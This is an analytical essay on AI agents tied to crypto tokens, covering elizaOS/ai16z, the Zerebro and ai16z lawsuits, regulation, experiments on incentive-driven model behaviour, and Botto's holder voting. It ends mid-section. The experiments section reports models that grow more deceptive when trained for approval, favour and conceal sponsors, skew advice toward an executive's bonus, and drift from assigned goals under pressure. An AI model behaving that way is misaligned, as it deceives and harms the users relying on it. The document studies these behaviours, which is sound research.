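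Developers around the project made matters worse by launching other tokens. Holders saw these as dilution, and some asked for free tokens as compensation. An automated analysis published by elizaOS that month linked "founder burnout" to the lack of a clear explanation of how these tokens helped holders. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026) for January 23 reports that Walters had banned developers from selling their tokens directly and required them to destroy any excess supply. One developer had just destroyed 70% of a token's supply after a crisis over its creator's 75% share. These rules protected buyers, but they also show that the founder of a software project was spending time on how his colleagues launched tokens.

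### The company closes and the founder gives up the token

Eliza Labs announced in April 2026 that it was shutting down. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026) for April 24 says that the separate foundation still had money and remained responsible for the token, and that a steering group would organize marketing and governance. Work on the framework continued at a high pace. Token holders had filed a class action that month, on April 16 according to Castro. But an April 12 update had already mentioned someone offering, in a personal capacity, to help keep the project going, so the company may have been in trouble before the lawsuit.

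On August 4 Walters wrote that the token was dead and that the foundation was closing too, because the settlement had taken the rest of its money. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) quotes him: "I am never letting a token come close to Eliza again." *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement* (Le, 2026) ends the same quotation with the word "maybe". Le's article went through an AI editing tool, but the difference matters because Walters had renounced memecoins once before.

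He told holders to expect no buybacks and no reduction in supply, and he blamed a culture of complaints and gambling. "We built cool shit but it was completely ignored because number down," he wrote. He also said he had made himself ill from overwork. This is direct testimony that a founder felt pressure from the token's price, but he wrote it after the project had failed and he had settled a lawsuit, when he had a strong reason to blame the holders.

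Walters said he once had $25 million in his wallet and "ran it to 0" instead of selling. If that was ai16z at its peak, it was about 1% of the supply, and a 10% rise in the price would have earned him $2.5 million on paper. He therefore had a strong personal interest in the token while the launchpad and buybacks were being planned. If he never sold, he did not profit from that interest, but his statement alone doesn't prove that he never sold.

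His interests had changed by August 2026. He owned the rights to Eliza, held no tokens, and had told followers on the same day that his team was raising capital. Investors would probably prefer that the new venture owe nothing to thousands of unhappy token holders. That day the project also opened a program that pays contributors from a monthly pool of $10,000 in USDC, so the payments give developers no direct reason to care about a token's price.

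### Which demands the project met

| Demand | When holders raised it | What the project did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official launchpad | December 2024 | Opened auto.fun in April 2025 | Lasting income for new projects; value for ai16z holders |
| Buybacks | December 2024 | Promised a small share of auto.fun's fees in April 2025; later discussed using cloud profits; ruled out all buybacks in August 2026 | Value for long-term holders; later, no money left |
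| Pools pairing agent tokens with the project's token, as on Virtuals | December 2024 | Announced them as a later addition to auto.fun | More liquidity for both tokens |
| Its own blockchain | December 2024 | Unveiled Jeju in October 2025, with a launch still to come in January 2026 | A chain suited to games and AI |
| No increase in supply | December 2024 | Increased it by up to 67% from November 2025 | Liquidity on several blockchains; money for growth |
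| More communication about the token | January 2026 | Admitted to poor communication and set up a steering group for marketing by April | A need to reorganize as Eliza Labs closed |

The project did the most to meet holders' demands when those demands also suited the team. A launchpad gave it a product and a possible income, and a blockchain would have given it more control over its technology. Keeping the token supply fixed, as holders demanded, would have ruled out the reserve the team wanted, and the project increased the supply instead. Either pressure from holders or the team's own interests could therefore explain most of the record, but only the team's interests explain the decision on supply. The buybacks are the best evidence that holders had some influence of their own, because they used money that the company could have spent on development.

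All of these demands concerned the company's plans, and none would have required changing AI Marc's stated goal of investing well. The only documented rule about what the project's characters could say kept them from naming certain tokens. Judging from the chats, holders seem to have cared much more about fees and supply than about what the agents said, though a dated history of AI Marc's instructions might show otherwise.

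The shift from an AI-run fund to a software framework lasted, but it fits the definition of mission drift poorly, because the framework's success and the difficulty of getting language models to trade both explain it without the token. The work on auto.fun, buybacks and the migration fits better. For much of 2025 the company worked to support a token its software did not need, and holders had asked for most of that work. Yet by January 2026 the same holders were complaining that the team talked only about building, and the software outlived the token.

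## What the lawsuits say about control and holders' rights

Token holders can also sue if voting, complaining or selling doesn't work. In 2026, two holders represented by Burwick Law each filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, asking to represent everyone in the same position.

On February 9 Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian, sued Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, the founders of Zerebro, an AI agent with a token of the same name. In April Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain, sued over ai16z. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* lists the defendants in his suit as Eliza Labs, Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson and the ai16z DAO. No court has ruled on whether either plaintiff's allegations are true.

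### Who had control, according to the plaintiffs

The entries on ai16z come from ClaimDepot and The Block, and those on Zerebro from the complaint in *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026).

| Control over | ai16z, as Pikabea alleges | Zerebro, as Beckwith alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | People operated it by hand | It needed the founders' scripting and oversight for everything it did |
| The money | Walters and other insiders controlled a fund that they had advertised as AI-governed | The founders controlled all the project's wallets and secretly traded against the public |
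| The supply | The defendants raised it from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion and gave 40% of the new total to insiders | The founders got about 17% before the public could buy |

According to ElizaOS (2026), Odilitime called the ai16z suit meritless and said the team had code to prove that it had built everything it promised. The code could answer one charge reported in Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud*, that the core technology did not exist as advertised. But showing who chose the fund's trades would require logs of the agent's decisions and a record of who had the wallet keys.

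ai16z's supply grew tenfold, but holders received six new tokens for each old one, so their share of the total fell by 40%. Pikabea alleges that the project did not disclose this beforehand, but the project's updates described the split in October 2025, before the migration began. Holders who didn't follow those updates could still have missed it. Pikabea also alleges that the whole 40% went to insiders, with 15% for private investors, 10% for the team and contributors, and the rest for entities that the defendants controlled. The project had said that part of it was for the foundation and the community. Which description is fairer depends on who could direct the foundation.

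Beckwith's figures on supply are easier to check because they come from the blockchain. On October 25, 2024, a single transaction created the Zerebro token on the launchpad Pump.fun and bought 153,285,714 of the one billion tokens. Pump.fun's curve then normally opened with balances of 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens. Adding 5 SOL to that curve buys 1.073 billion × 5 ÷ 35 tokens, or 153,285,714, which matches the purchase. The complaint describes the founders' tokens as having cost effectively nothing. If the founders owned the wallet that made this purchase, they paid about 5 SOL, or less than $1,000, for 15% of the supply.

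Beckwith alleges that the founders then spread their tokens across a network of wallets, traded to make the market look busy, and sold to the public. His lawyers traced more than $12 million to exchanges and similar ways of cashing out, and they estimate the total at about $50 million, including money they haven't traced. Ten wallets that received 22,991 tokens each allegedly made about $200,000 apiece in 11 days. Selling those tokens alone wouldn't explain the profits, because the complaint values the founders' 17% at tens of millions of dollars at the peak, which makes 22,991 tokens worth at most about $14,000. The wallets may also have traded with other money.

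The wallets that held Zerebro's token had a combined gain of $8.4 million by February 2026, according to Yu, Zhao and Sui's study of investment agents. That total may include the founders' wallets, so it doesn't contradict Beckwith. If it does include them, and the founders did take out $50 million, the other holders had a combined loss of about $42 million.

Both projects had offered holders some influence. Castro reports that ai16z's holders could propose and vote on investments and buybacks, and could also advise the AI. But whoever runs the AI still decides whether to follow that advice. If Pikabea is right that people ran the AI, holders who thought they were advising a machine were advising Walters and his colleagues.

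Beckwith alleges that Zerebro's founders promised token holders a role in governance, with influence over the treasury and the product roadmap, but never built a way for them to exercise it. Even if kept, the alleged promise would not have given holders a say over the agent's instructions.

### How the ai16z case ended

Eliza Labs was in trouble before Pikabea sued. According to ElizaOS's April 12 update, Walters's reasons for closing the company were a worsening market, missed revenue targets and a treasury "trending toward zero". Reports date the filing to between April 16 and 21, but lawyers may already have been involved when the update appeared. On April 23, ElizaOS recorded Odilitime's explanation that the project's X account had been inactive for nearly a month because counsel had advised silence about the lawsuit, which would mean the silence began in late March.

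The case ended on July 8, 2026. The dismissal was with prejudice for Pikabea, who can't bring the same claims again, but without prejudice for the rest of the proposed class, whose members can still sue.

On August 4, Walters wrote that the project had settled by giving the rest of its treasury to a group of holders represented by Burwick Law. He called their claim "ridiculous" and said the project couldn't afford to fight it. A day later, Castro reported that public filings contained no settlement terms, so the amount paid and the names of the recipients are not public.

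The Block imprecisely described this as settling the class action. A class settlement needs a judge's approval and normally binds every member who doesn't opt out. The court never certified a class here, and the dismissal left other holders' claims open. Those holders are still poorly placed to recover money, because the treasury that might have paid them has gone to someone else.

A group of holders gained control of where the treasury went by suing, without any known vote. Neither The Block nor Castro mentions the remaining holders voting on the payment. Burwick Law had asked for a court order treating the treasury as money owed to investors, but the case settled before a judge decided whether holders had any right to it.

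### Why they sued as misled buyers

Shareholders who object to how directors run a company can accuse them of breaching their legal duties. Neither Pikabea nor Beckwith claimed that the founders owed token holders such duties. Both relied on New York's laws against deceptive business practices and false advertising, and on claims of negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. Pikabea added claims under similar California laws, and Beckwith added claims of fraud and breach of contract.

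Beckwith's contract claim comes closest to treating governance as a right. Beckwith argues that Zerebro's white paper, website and public statements set the terms on which people bought the token, and that the founders broke those terms by never providing a way to govern the project. But a judge might see those statements as advertising that created no contract.

New York's deceptive-practices law makes a class action easier because buyers don't each have to prove that they relied on a particular statement. Thousands of buyers will have read different posts, and some may have read none. But Beckwith brings the New York claims only for people who lived in the state when they bought. He is Canadian, so he needs another plaintiff to represent them.

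The complaint in *Lee v. Pasternak*, a case in the same court over a different token, also presents buyers as consumers. It alleges that the token's founder promised buybacks and a controlled supply, then created new tokens for insiders.

In a consumer case, the court decides whether the seller misled buyers about who had control. It doesn't have to decide who should have had control, and a plaintiff who wins mostly gets money. Beckwith also asks for a full accounting of the project's wallets and corrections on the channels where the founders advertised, but he does not ask for holders to get a vote.

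### What US regulators have said about these tokens

The plaintiffs also had reason to avoid federal securities law. The *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, published in February 2025 by staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, concluded that this law protects neither buyers nor holders of typical memecoins, because the staff viewed the buyers as only speculating. The staff applied the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, which depends on whether people are investing in an enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the managerial efforts of others.

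The SEC staff's statement on memecoins has no legal force, and it excludes products that use the memecoin label to evade the law. It leaves fraud to other federal and state authorities. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) noted in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that it was still unclear who would oversee memecoins.

According to a footnote, promoters who mainly hype a coin and get it listed on exchanges probably do too little to bring it under securities law. A token is more likely to be covered if its team promises to build a product and make buyers a profit. Founders who only promote their token may therefore face less regulation than founders who publicly commit to a mission.

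In March 2026 the SEC adopted an interpretation, published with guidance from the CFTC, the commodities regulator (SEC and CFTC, 2026). The interpretation sorts crypto assets into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and securities, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework*. Memecoins count as collectibles, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification*. There is no separate category for agent tokens.

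According to Chapman and Cutler's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026), the issuer's promises matter, not the technology. Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies the Application of Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* adds that these promises must be explicit and unambiguous about the essential work the team will do.

By these standards GOAT, which a stranger created as a joke, looks like a collectible. ai16z is harder to classify because it sold tokens to fill a fund and described the buyers as partners who would share in the gains. Pikabea's allegation that people ran the fund could support treating the sale as an investment contract, because the profits would then have depended on those people's efforts. Zerebro's token might also qualify because of its promised products. But a plaintiff who sued under securities law would first have to show that the token is a security,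 while consumer claims can succeed either way.

Mondaq's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* points out that the CFTC's powers against fraud and manipulation may apply even if an agent token counts as a collectible. Those powers could cover the kind of trading that Beckwith alleges.

### Whether a DAO member can be liable

Pikabea sued the ai16z DAO, whose members were token holders, and the people he wanted to represent were also token holders. This raises the question of whether some holders were on both sides of the case.

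Federal courts in California have allowed several cases against DAOs to go ahead. When the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, outside parties filed briefs arguing that the DAO was not an association that could be sued. Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* reports that the court sided with the CFTC. The court rejected the argument that the DAO was only a technological tool, because the CFTC had described the DAO as a group of individual token holders.

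In a later case against bZx DAO, the plaintiffs argued that anyone with a governance token was a partner, and the judge let the case continue. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* explains that California treats people who run a business together for profit as partners by default, whatever they intended, unless they register a company or another kind of organization. Each partner can be liable for everything the partnership owes.

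*Samuels v. Lido DAO* suggests that buying a DAO's tokens, without taking part in its governance, is not enough to make an investor liable for the DAO's actions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), the court allowed claims against three investment firms because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that they took part in governing the DAO. One was Andreessen Horowitz, whose name ai16z had parodied. The court dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot. As Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* explains, the plaintiff had alleged that Robot bought tokens and that one of its partners praised the DAO, but not that it took part in governance.

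On this reasoning, someone who only bought ai16z tokens would face little risk of liability, while a large holder who proposed investments and voted on buybacks might count as a partner. That could discourage the holders best placed to supervise an agent from taking part, because they might become liable for what its operator does. A project can reduce this risk by registering a legal entity. The ai16z case ended without a ruling on whether its DAO was a partnership, and the California decisions would not have bound a court in New York.

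### What an unproved complaint can show

A judge deciding whether a case may continue assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a ruling for the plaintiff at that stage doesn't establish what happened. National Law Review's *Court Finds FAC Adequately Pled DAO Was A Partnership Under California Law* notes that the judge in the bZx case made this assumption. The Zerebro case had produced no reported ruling by early December 2026.

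Apart from what Beckwith did himself, his complaint rests on "information and belief", which here means his lawyers' investigation. Outsiders can still use the posts it reproduces to check what the founders promised, and the blockchain to check when tokens moved. Beckwith infers who owned the wallets. He traces them back to the wallet that created the token, and says that Cortes publicly identified one of them as the development team's. Jeffy Yu has blamed hackers for some of the wallets and attributed others to Cortes. If the case continues, records from the exchanges that received the money could help establish who owned them.

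Beckwith's claim that ZerePy, Zerebro's toolkit for developers, never existed is weaker, because the complaint itself includes a chart of changes to ZerePy's public code. The complaint calls that code little more than placeholder files. Running the code would be a better test than counting the changes.

Neither plaintiff alleges mission drift. Both allege that the founders misled buyers from the start, but they had a legal reason to do so, because a court can award damages for a false statement much more easily than for a change of priorities. A founder who honestly planned an AI fund and later turned to supporting the token's price may have let buyers down without lying to them. Lawyers would probably allege deception even in a case of real drift, so the absence of a drift claim in these two complaints is not evidence that no drift occurred.

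## Experiments on models rewarded for sales, attention or a sponsor's interest

Project records and court filings can't separate a token's effect from everything else happening to a project at the time. An experiment could do so by running the same agent with and without a token. No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have shown an agent the price of its own token and measured what it then posted. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments on models that sell products, seek votes or likes, recommend a sponsor's goods, or advise an executive whose bonus is at stake.

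These experiments cover three ways a market could change what a model writes: somebody could train the model on its audience's approval, the operator could tell it to promote something, or its input could include information about the market without any instruction to act on it. Most tokenized agents used a general model with a written character, and nobody retrained them on the token's price, so the results about training apply to them least.

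### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign speeches based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. In all three settings, El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

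For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, gave their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people would say about each version. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

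To measure the side effects, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about every message, before and after training. For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained a number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. For sales, it checked whether the pitch encouraged or excused conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. These are the results with text feedback:

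| Setting and problem | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: deception | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: deception | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
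| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figures are harder to interpret. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Its election figures combine results from different models. The percentages also make some small changes look large, such as Llama's 14% rise in sales deception, which amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024.

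Qwen's social media result is more serious, with about 32 more posts containing unsupported figures. But in the same setting, Llama's posts became more popular while its disinformation fell, so a model can gain approval without inventing more numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Training again made the models more popular. On average, deceptive sales pitches and populist campaign language increased, as they had with the original audience, but election disinformation didn't change. Encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The evidence that training for approval causes harm is therefore stronger for deceptive sales pitches and populism than for disinformation.

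The measurements are also crude. The disinformation check would pass an invented quotation and flag a correct figure drawn from the model's general knowledge. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 messages, but that sample contained only 20 messages per question, too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate alone could account for all the flagged sales pitches that Qwen wrote before training.

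The gain in popularity carried over to real people in the one case tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

These results suggest that if an operator trained an agent on which posts raised its token's price, the agent would learn to sell better and perhaps exaggerate more. They don't show whether it would neglect another task, because the models' only task was to persuade the audience.

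A market can also select instructions without anyone training a model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes 20 agents that earned money by solving arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. Agents that went bankrupt dropped out, and each replacement received an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents solving arithmetic problems have nothing to promote, but founders who copy the character of the agent with the most valuable token would be selecting instructions in a similar way.

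### Instructions that favor a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a booking assistant on a flight website. The instructions encouraged each model to favor sponsoring airlines but didn't require it to. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer wealth.

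Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The main test had no version without a sponsor, but little besides the sponsorship would have led a model to choose the expensive flight.

In a follow-up, the instructions stated a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. Most models responded to how much the extra cost would hurt the customer, but less consistently to the size of the commission. Some already recommended the sponsor so often that they may have had little room to respond. Still, this suggests that simply asking an agent to support a token could affect it more than telling it how much its operator would gain.

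When a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the sponsoring payday lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%. But when a customer asked to book with an airline that wasn't the sponsor and Claude brought up the sponsored flight anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. An agent could likewise refuse to recommend a ruinous investment and still not mention that its operator owns the token it is discussing.

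*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1%. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero. People can use this defense when they ask an agent for advice, but not when they only read its posts on X.

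*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether models that follow a sponsor's instructions change what people do. In the study, 2,012 people each chose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book |
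|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The neutral chatbot is a good comparison because it had the same interface and also listed the sponsored books first. The instruction to persuade added 34 percentage points, while the labels and warning made no statistically significant difference. The models often promoted the sponsored books by adding critical caveats to the others. Anyone checking whether aixbt favored its own token should therefore look at how it described rival tokens as well as how often it praised its own.

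Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had been among the most resistant in the flight experiment. Their instruction was firmer than the one in that experiment, and a sponsored book did the reader little harm. A model's resistance in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to promote a token, particularly if the operator describes the token as good for its holders.

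### A bonus that the model can see

An agent might see its token's price but have no instructions about it. The closest experiment to this case is in *Loyalty Capture*, where So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut certain spending. The models could see that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. They had instructions to be objective but none to help with the bonus.

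Across 5,757 trials, So and Imas varied whether the spending was on research, marketing or equipment; whether the company was on course to reach the target or miss it by $30,000; and whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Missing the target could be a sensible reason to change the advice regardless of who read it, so they used the auditor condition as the comparison.

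Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the research or marketing budget when the company was about to miss the target than when it was on course. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. Chance could plausibly explain this gap of 3.8 points (p = 0.065 in a one-sided test). Compared with the board and auditor groups combined, the gap was 4.2 points, with stronger evidence (p = 0.027).

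Two further checks suggest that the bonus mattered. The target had no detectable effect on the equipment decision, a decision that wouldn't have changed operating income. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the chief executive, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to that executive and 4.2 points when it belonged to a colleague.

Five of the eight models showed increases of 9.5 to 18.8 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini showed no significant increase. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight to include some models they expected to respond and some they didn't, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in models generally.

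A token's price would probably be a weaker influence than this bonus, because an agent can't know how far a post will move the market, while the models could calculate exactly how much spending to cut to get the bonus. But the bonus appeared only once, and an agent might see its token's price thousands of times.

### Messages that push an agent off its goal

Token holders also send messages to agents, and Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied similar pressure in a simulated investment firm. They gave an agent the goal of either making a profit or reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails from the firm's stakeholders that argued for the other goal but never told it to switch.

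Arike and colleagues compared 20 runs per condition with runs that had no such messages. A drift score of 0.2 means the agent put 20 percentage points less of its budget into investments that fit its goal than it did without the pressure. Given a brief statement of their goal, agents pushed from emissions toward profit scored between 0.25 and 0.37, while those pushed the other way scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Pressure toward profit, which is more like what token holders exert, had the weaker but still substantial effect in this experiment.

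More emphatic instructions, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal, significantly reduced drift in all four models. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from the generation available during the token boom. An ElizaOS character needs only one sentence of biography, so some tokenized agents may have had instructions closer to the brief version.

Newer models drift less from their assigned goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation with emphatic instructions and ten runs per model. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. However, the goal in this test was profit and the messages were in favor of lower emissions, so the results don't show how well these models would resist pressure to make money.

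Their resistance also weakened when Menon and colleagues had them take over from an older model that had already drifted from its assigned goal. After receiving the older model's history as input, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. An operator who gives an agent a newer model but keeps its old posts and memories could therefore preserve a habit of promotion.

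In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the written goal after 15 rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Barton and colleagues saw a similar failure in the trading agent that kept citing a strategy its user had deleted. Removing a line about the token from an agent's character file may therefore not be enough to restore the agent's old behavior.

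### What tokenized agents were exposed to

Few, if any, of these agents were trained on approval. Ayrey trained Truth Terminal further, but on text he had chosen and before GOAT existed. Yu and colleagues report that several investment agents raised their treasuries through memecoin launches, which made the agents' budgets depend on speculation but didn't involve retraining their models.

Some agents had instructions or plans that involved promotion. Luna's makers had planned its token updates, and aixbt's job was to discuss tokens. Most agents' full instructions are not public, so nobody can say how many agents were told to promote their own token.

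Market information was much more common. Any agent that read its replies could see messages from holders, and an ElizaOS agent with the Solana plugin could also see the value of its wallet.

In these experiments, instructions to promote had large effects, while a visible bonus added only a few points on average and had no clear effect on some models. The studies measured different things, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But if an agent running on a recent model promotes its token heavily for months, its instructions are a more likely cause than the token price in its input. Truth Terminal's burst of coin promotion followed no known instruction, which suggests that messages can also cause an agent to promote a token for a time, although Truth Terminal's training made it unusually receptive to GOAT.

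### An experiment with and without a token

A direct test could use an agent whose mission has checkable results, such as answering beginners' questions about astronomy on a simulated social network. Researchers would give every copy the same model, character and questions, and randomly assign each to one of five groups:

| Group | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| No token | Ordinary messages and the price of wheat |
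| Token mentioned | The same, plus a neutral sentence saying that the agent has a token |
| Visible price | The neutral sentence, with the token's price instead of the price of wheat |
| Holders' messages | The neutral sentence and the price of wheat, with some ordinary messages replaced by holders' messages about the token |
| Told to promote | The neutral sentence and the price of wheat, plus an instruction to support the token |

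Showing the agent the price of wheat would test whether any changing number distracts it. The ordinary messages should include complaints as emotional as the token holders', for example about slow answers, so that any difference between groups comes from the subject of the messages and not their tone. Telling one group to promote the token would check that the scoring can detect promotion. In the group that sees the token's price, the price should rise in half the runs and fall in the other half, because the theory of token pressure predicts more promotion after a fall.

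Graders who don't know which group a post came from would score mission work by counting correct and useful answers. They would count promotion in replies separately from promotion in unprompted posts, because an agent that answers a holder's question about the token may only be polite, while an unprompted post about the token takes the place of one about astronomy. The count should include criticism of rival tokens, because the models in the e-book experiment often disparaged the alternatives.

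The simulation could run for 30 days, with the token's price and the holders' messages removed for the last ten. If promotion stopped at once, the agent would have been responding to its input. If it continued, the result would be closer to the lasting shift required for mission drift. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with brief and emphatic versions of the mission, and with models from 2024 and 2026.

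The effect may be small, so detecting it may take many runs. Suppose the promotional share of posts has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. An 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, about the gap So and Imas found, would require roughly 98 runs per group, or 490 for each model and version of the mission. With 20 runs per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

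A cheaper pilot could replay recorded situations with different instructions. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), a study of agents that traded real money, got its strongest causal evidence from such comparisons before launch. For either version, researchers should publish the scoring software and instructions. When Maier and colleagues first reconstructed the flight experiment from its written description, a limit on the judging model's output length led to a sponsored rate of 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%.

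If holders' messages caused promotion but the visible price didn't, an operator could reduce promotion by filtering replies. If only the group told to promote did so, researchers studying real agents should focus on who wrote the instructions and why. That would require a separate experiment on people. Researchers could ask developers to run the same astronomy agent for a month, pay half of them a fixed fee and the other half partly in a simulated token with a cash value, and record every change they made to its instructions.

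## Comparison cases: holders who vote on output, and agents without tokens

In most of the best-documented cases, token holders had no vote on what the agent made or said. Holders of BOTTO, the token of an AI artist called Botto, have voted on its work since October 2021, when the project began selling one image a week. The sales continued into 2026, after the markets for digital art and agent tokens had both crashed. Botto's record shows what holders do when they have real influence over an agent's work. Agents without tokens are a useful comparison because if one neglects its mission, its own token can't be the cause.

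### From 70,000 images to one sale

The artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto. According to Botto's documentation of its art engine, the software writes prompts from random words and phrases, and image models turn them into as many as 70,000 images a week. A "taste model" trained on past votes picks 350 of these to join a pool of about a thousand. Members compare images in pairs and spend voting points on the ones they prefer. They get points by staking BOTTO, holding certain passes or logging in. The image with the most points becomes an NFT, which the project auctions on the marketplace SuperRare.

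The votes also affect later images, because the software reuses features of prompts that led to popular images and the taste model learns to predict how people will vote. The model's training gives more weight to the number of voters than to the number of points, so 500 votes from separate people count for more than 2,000 from one person. A large holder can therefore decide what Botto sells this week more easily than what it makes next year. The training ignores sale prices, so buyers' tastes affect the art mainly through voters who try to anticipate them.

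This arrangement gives holders more direct influence than a vote on Virtuals, because the software learns from the votes without an operator having to load a new model. Holders also choose a theme for each 13-week period from ten that a language model proposes. But only Klingemann works on the AI code, and he adjusts how the training uses votes.

*Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026), a study of Botto's documentation, describes influence over the project as "distributed but asymmetrical", since people vote only on images that the taste model has already selected. In 2022 the model selected 350 of about 4,000 images a week, or 9%. It now selects only 0.5% of 70,000.

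### Whether voters choose what sells

At launch, the project spent all its sales income on buying and destroying BOTTO tokens. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein acknowledge in *Botto* (2022) that this encouraged holders to vote for images that would fetch high prices. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that members may still be torn between voting by personal taste and voting "because you think this will sell".

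Botto's *Auction* explains that SuperRare keeps 15% of each sale. Of the rest, 40% goes to voters, 50% to the treasury and 10% to members who have earned reputation points. If a work sells for 1 ether, voters share 0.34 ether, and someone who cast 1% of the rewarded points gets 0.0034 ether, or about $16 at the price in late 2025. Doubling the sale price would earn that voter only another $16, so most members have little financial reason to vote against their taste. Large holders have more reason to consider what buyers want, especially if a famous sale would also raise the price of BOTTO. An early proposal on Botto's forum made a similar point about the original design, calling the incentive to help make great art "weakly tied" to members' rewards.

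Voting could also narrow the art even if voters ignore money, because a model trained on past favorites tends to pick similar images. To counter this, the software includes some images unlike earlier ones. But the project also drops image models that voters rarely choose, which can narrow the art further. In Verse's *Is Botto's Art Any Good?*, a promotional interview about a side project of art made with code, a speaker describes Botto as moving toward minimalism and abstraction while members cut more than 600 algorithms to 22. That is at least a change of style, though a promotional interview about a side project is limited evidence.

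The voting records would be better evidence, but the weekly votes take place inside Botto's app, where outsiders can't inspect them. Yu and Wohl leave the analysis of voting patterns to future research. A researcher could still compare the voters' choices with those from the last week of each period, when voting pauses and the taste model chooses the work to sell. If voters were favoring works they expected to sell well, their choices might resemble recent high-priced works more closely than the model's do. The comparison would probably understate the effect of sales on voting, because the model learned its taste from the same voters.

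In May 2026 holders approved a larger test. MannyBotto (2026), the account that posts many of the project's numbered proposals, had proposed it in *BIP-96*. Each week for a full period, the software would pick one of the 20 leading images and publish its reasons, while the voters' favorite still went on sale.

### Turnout and large holders

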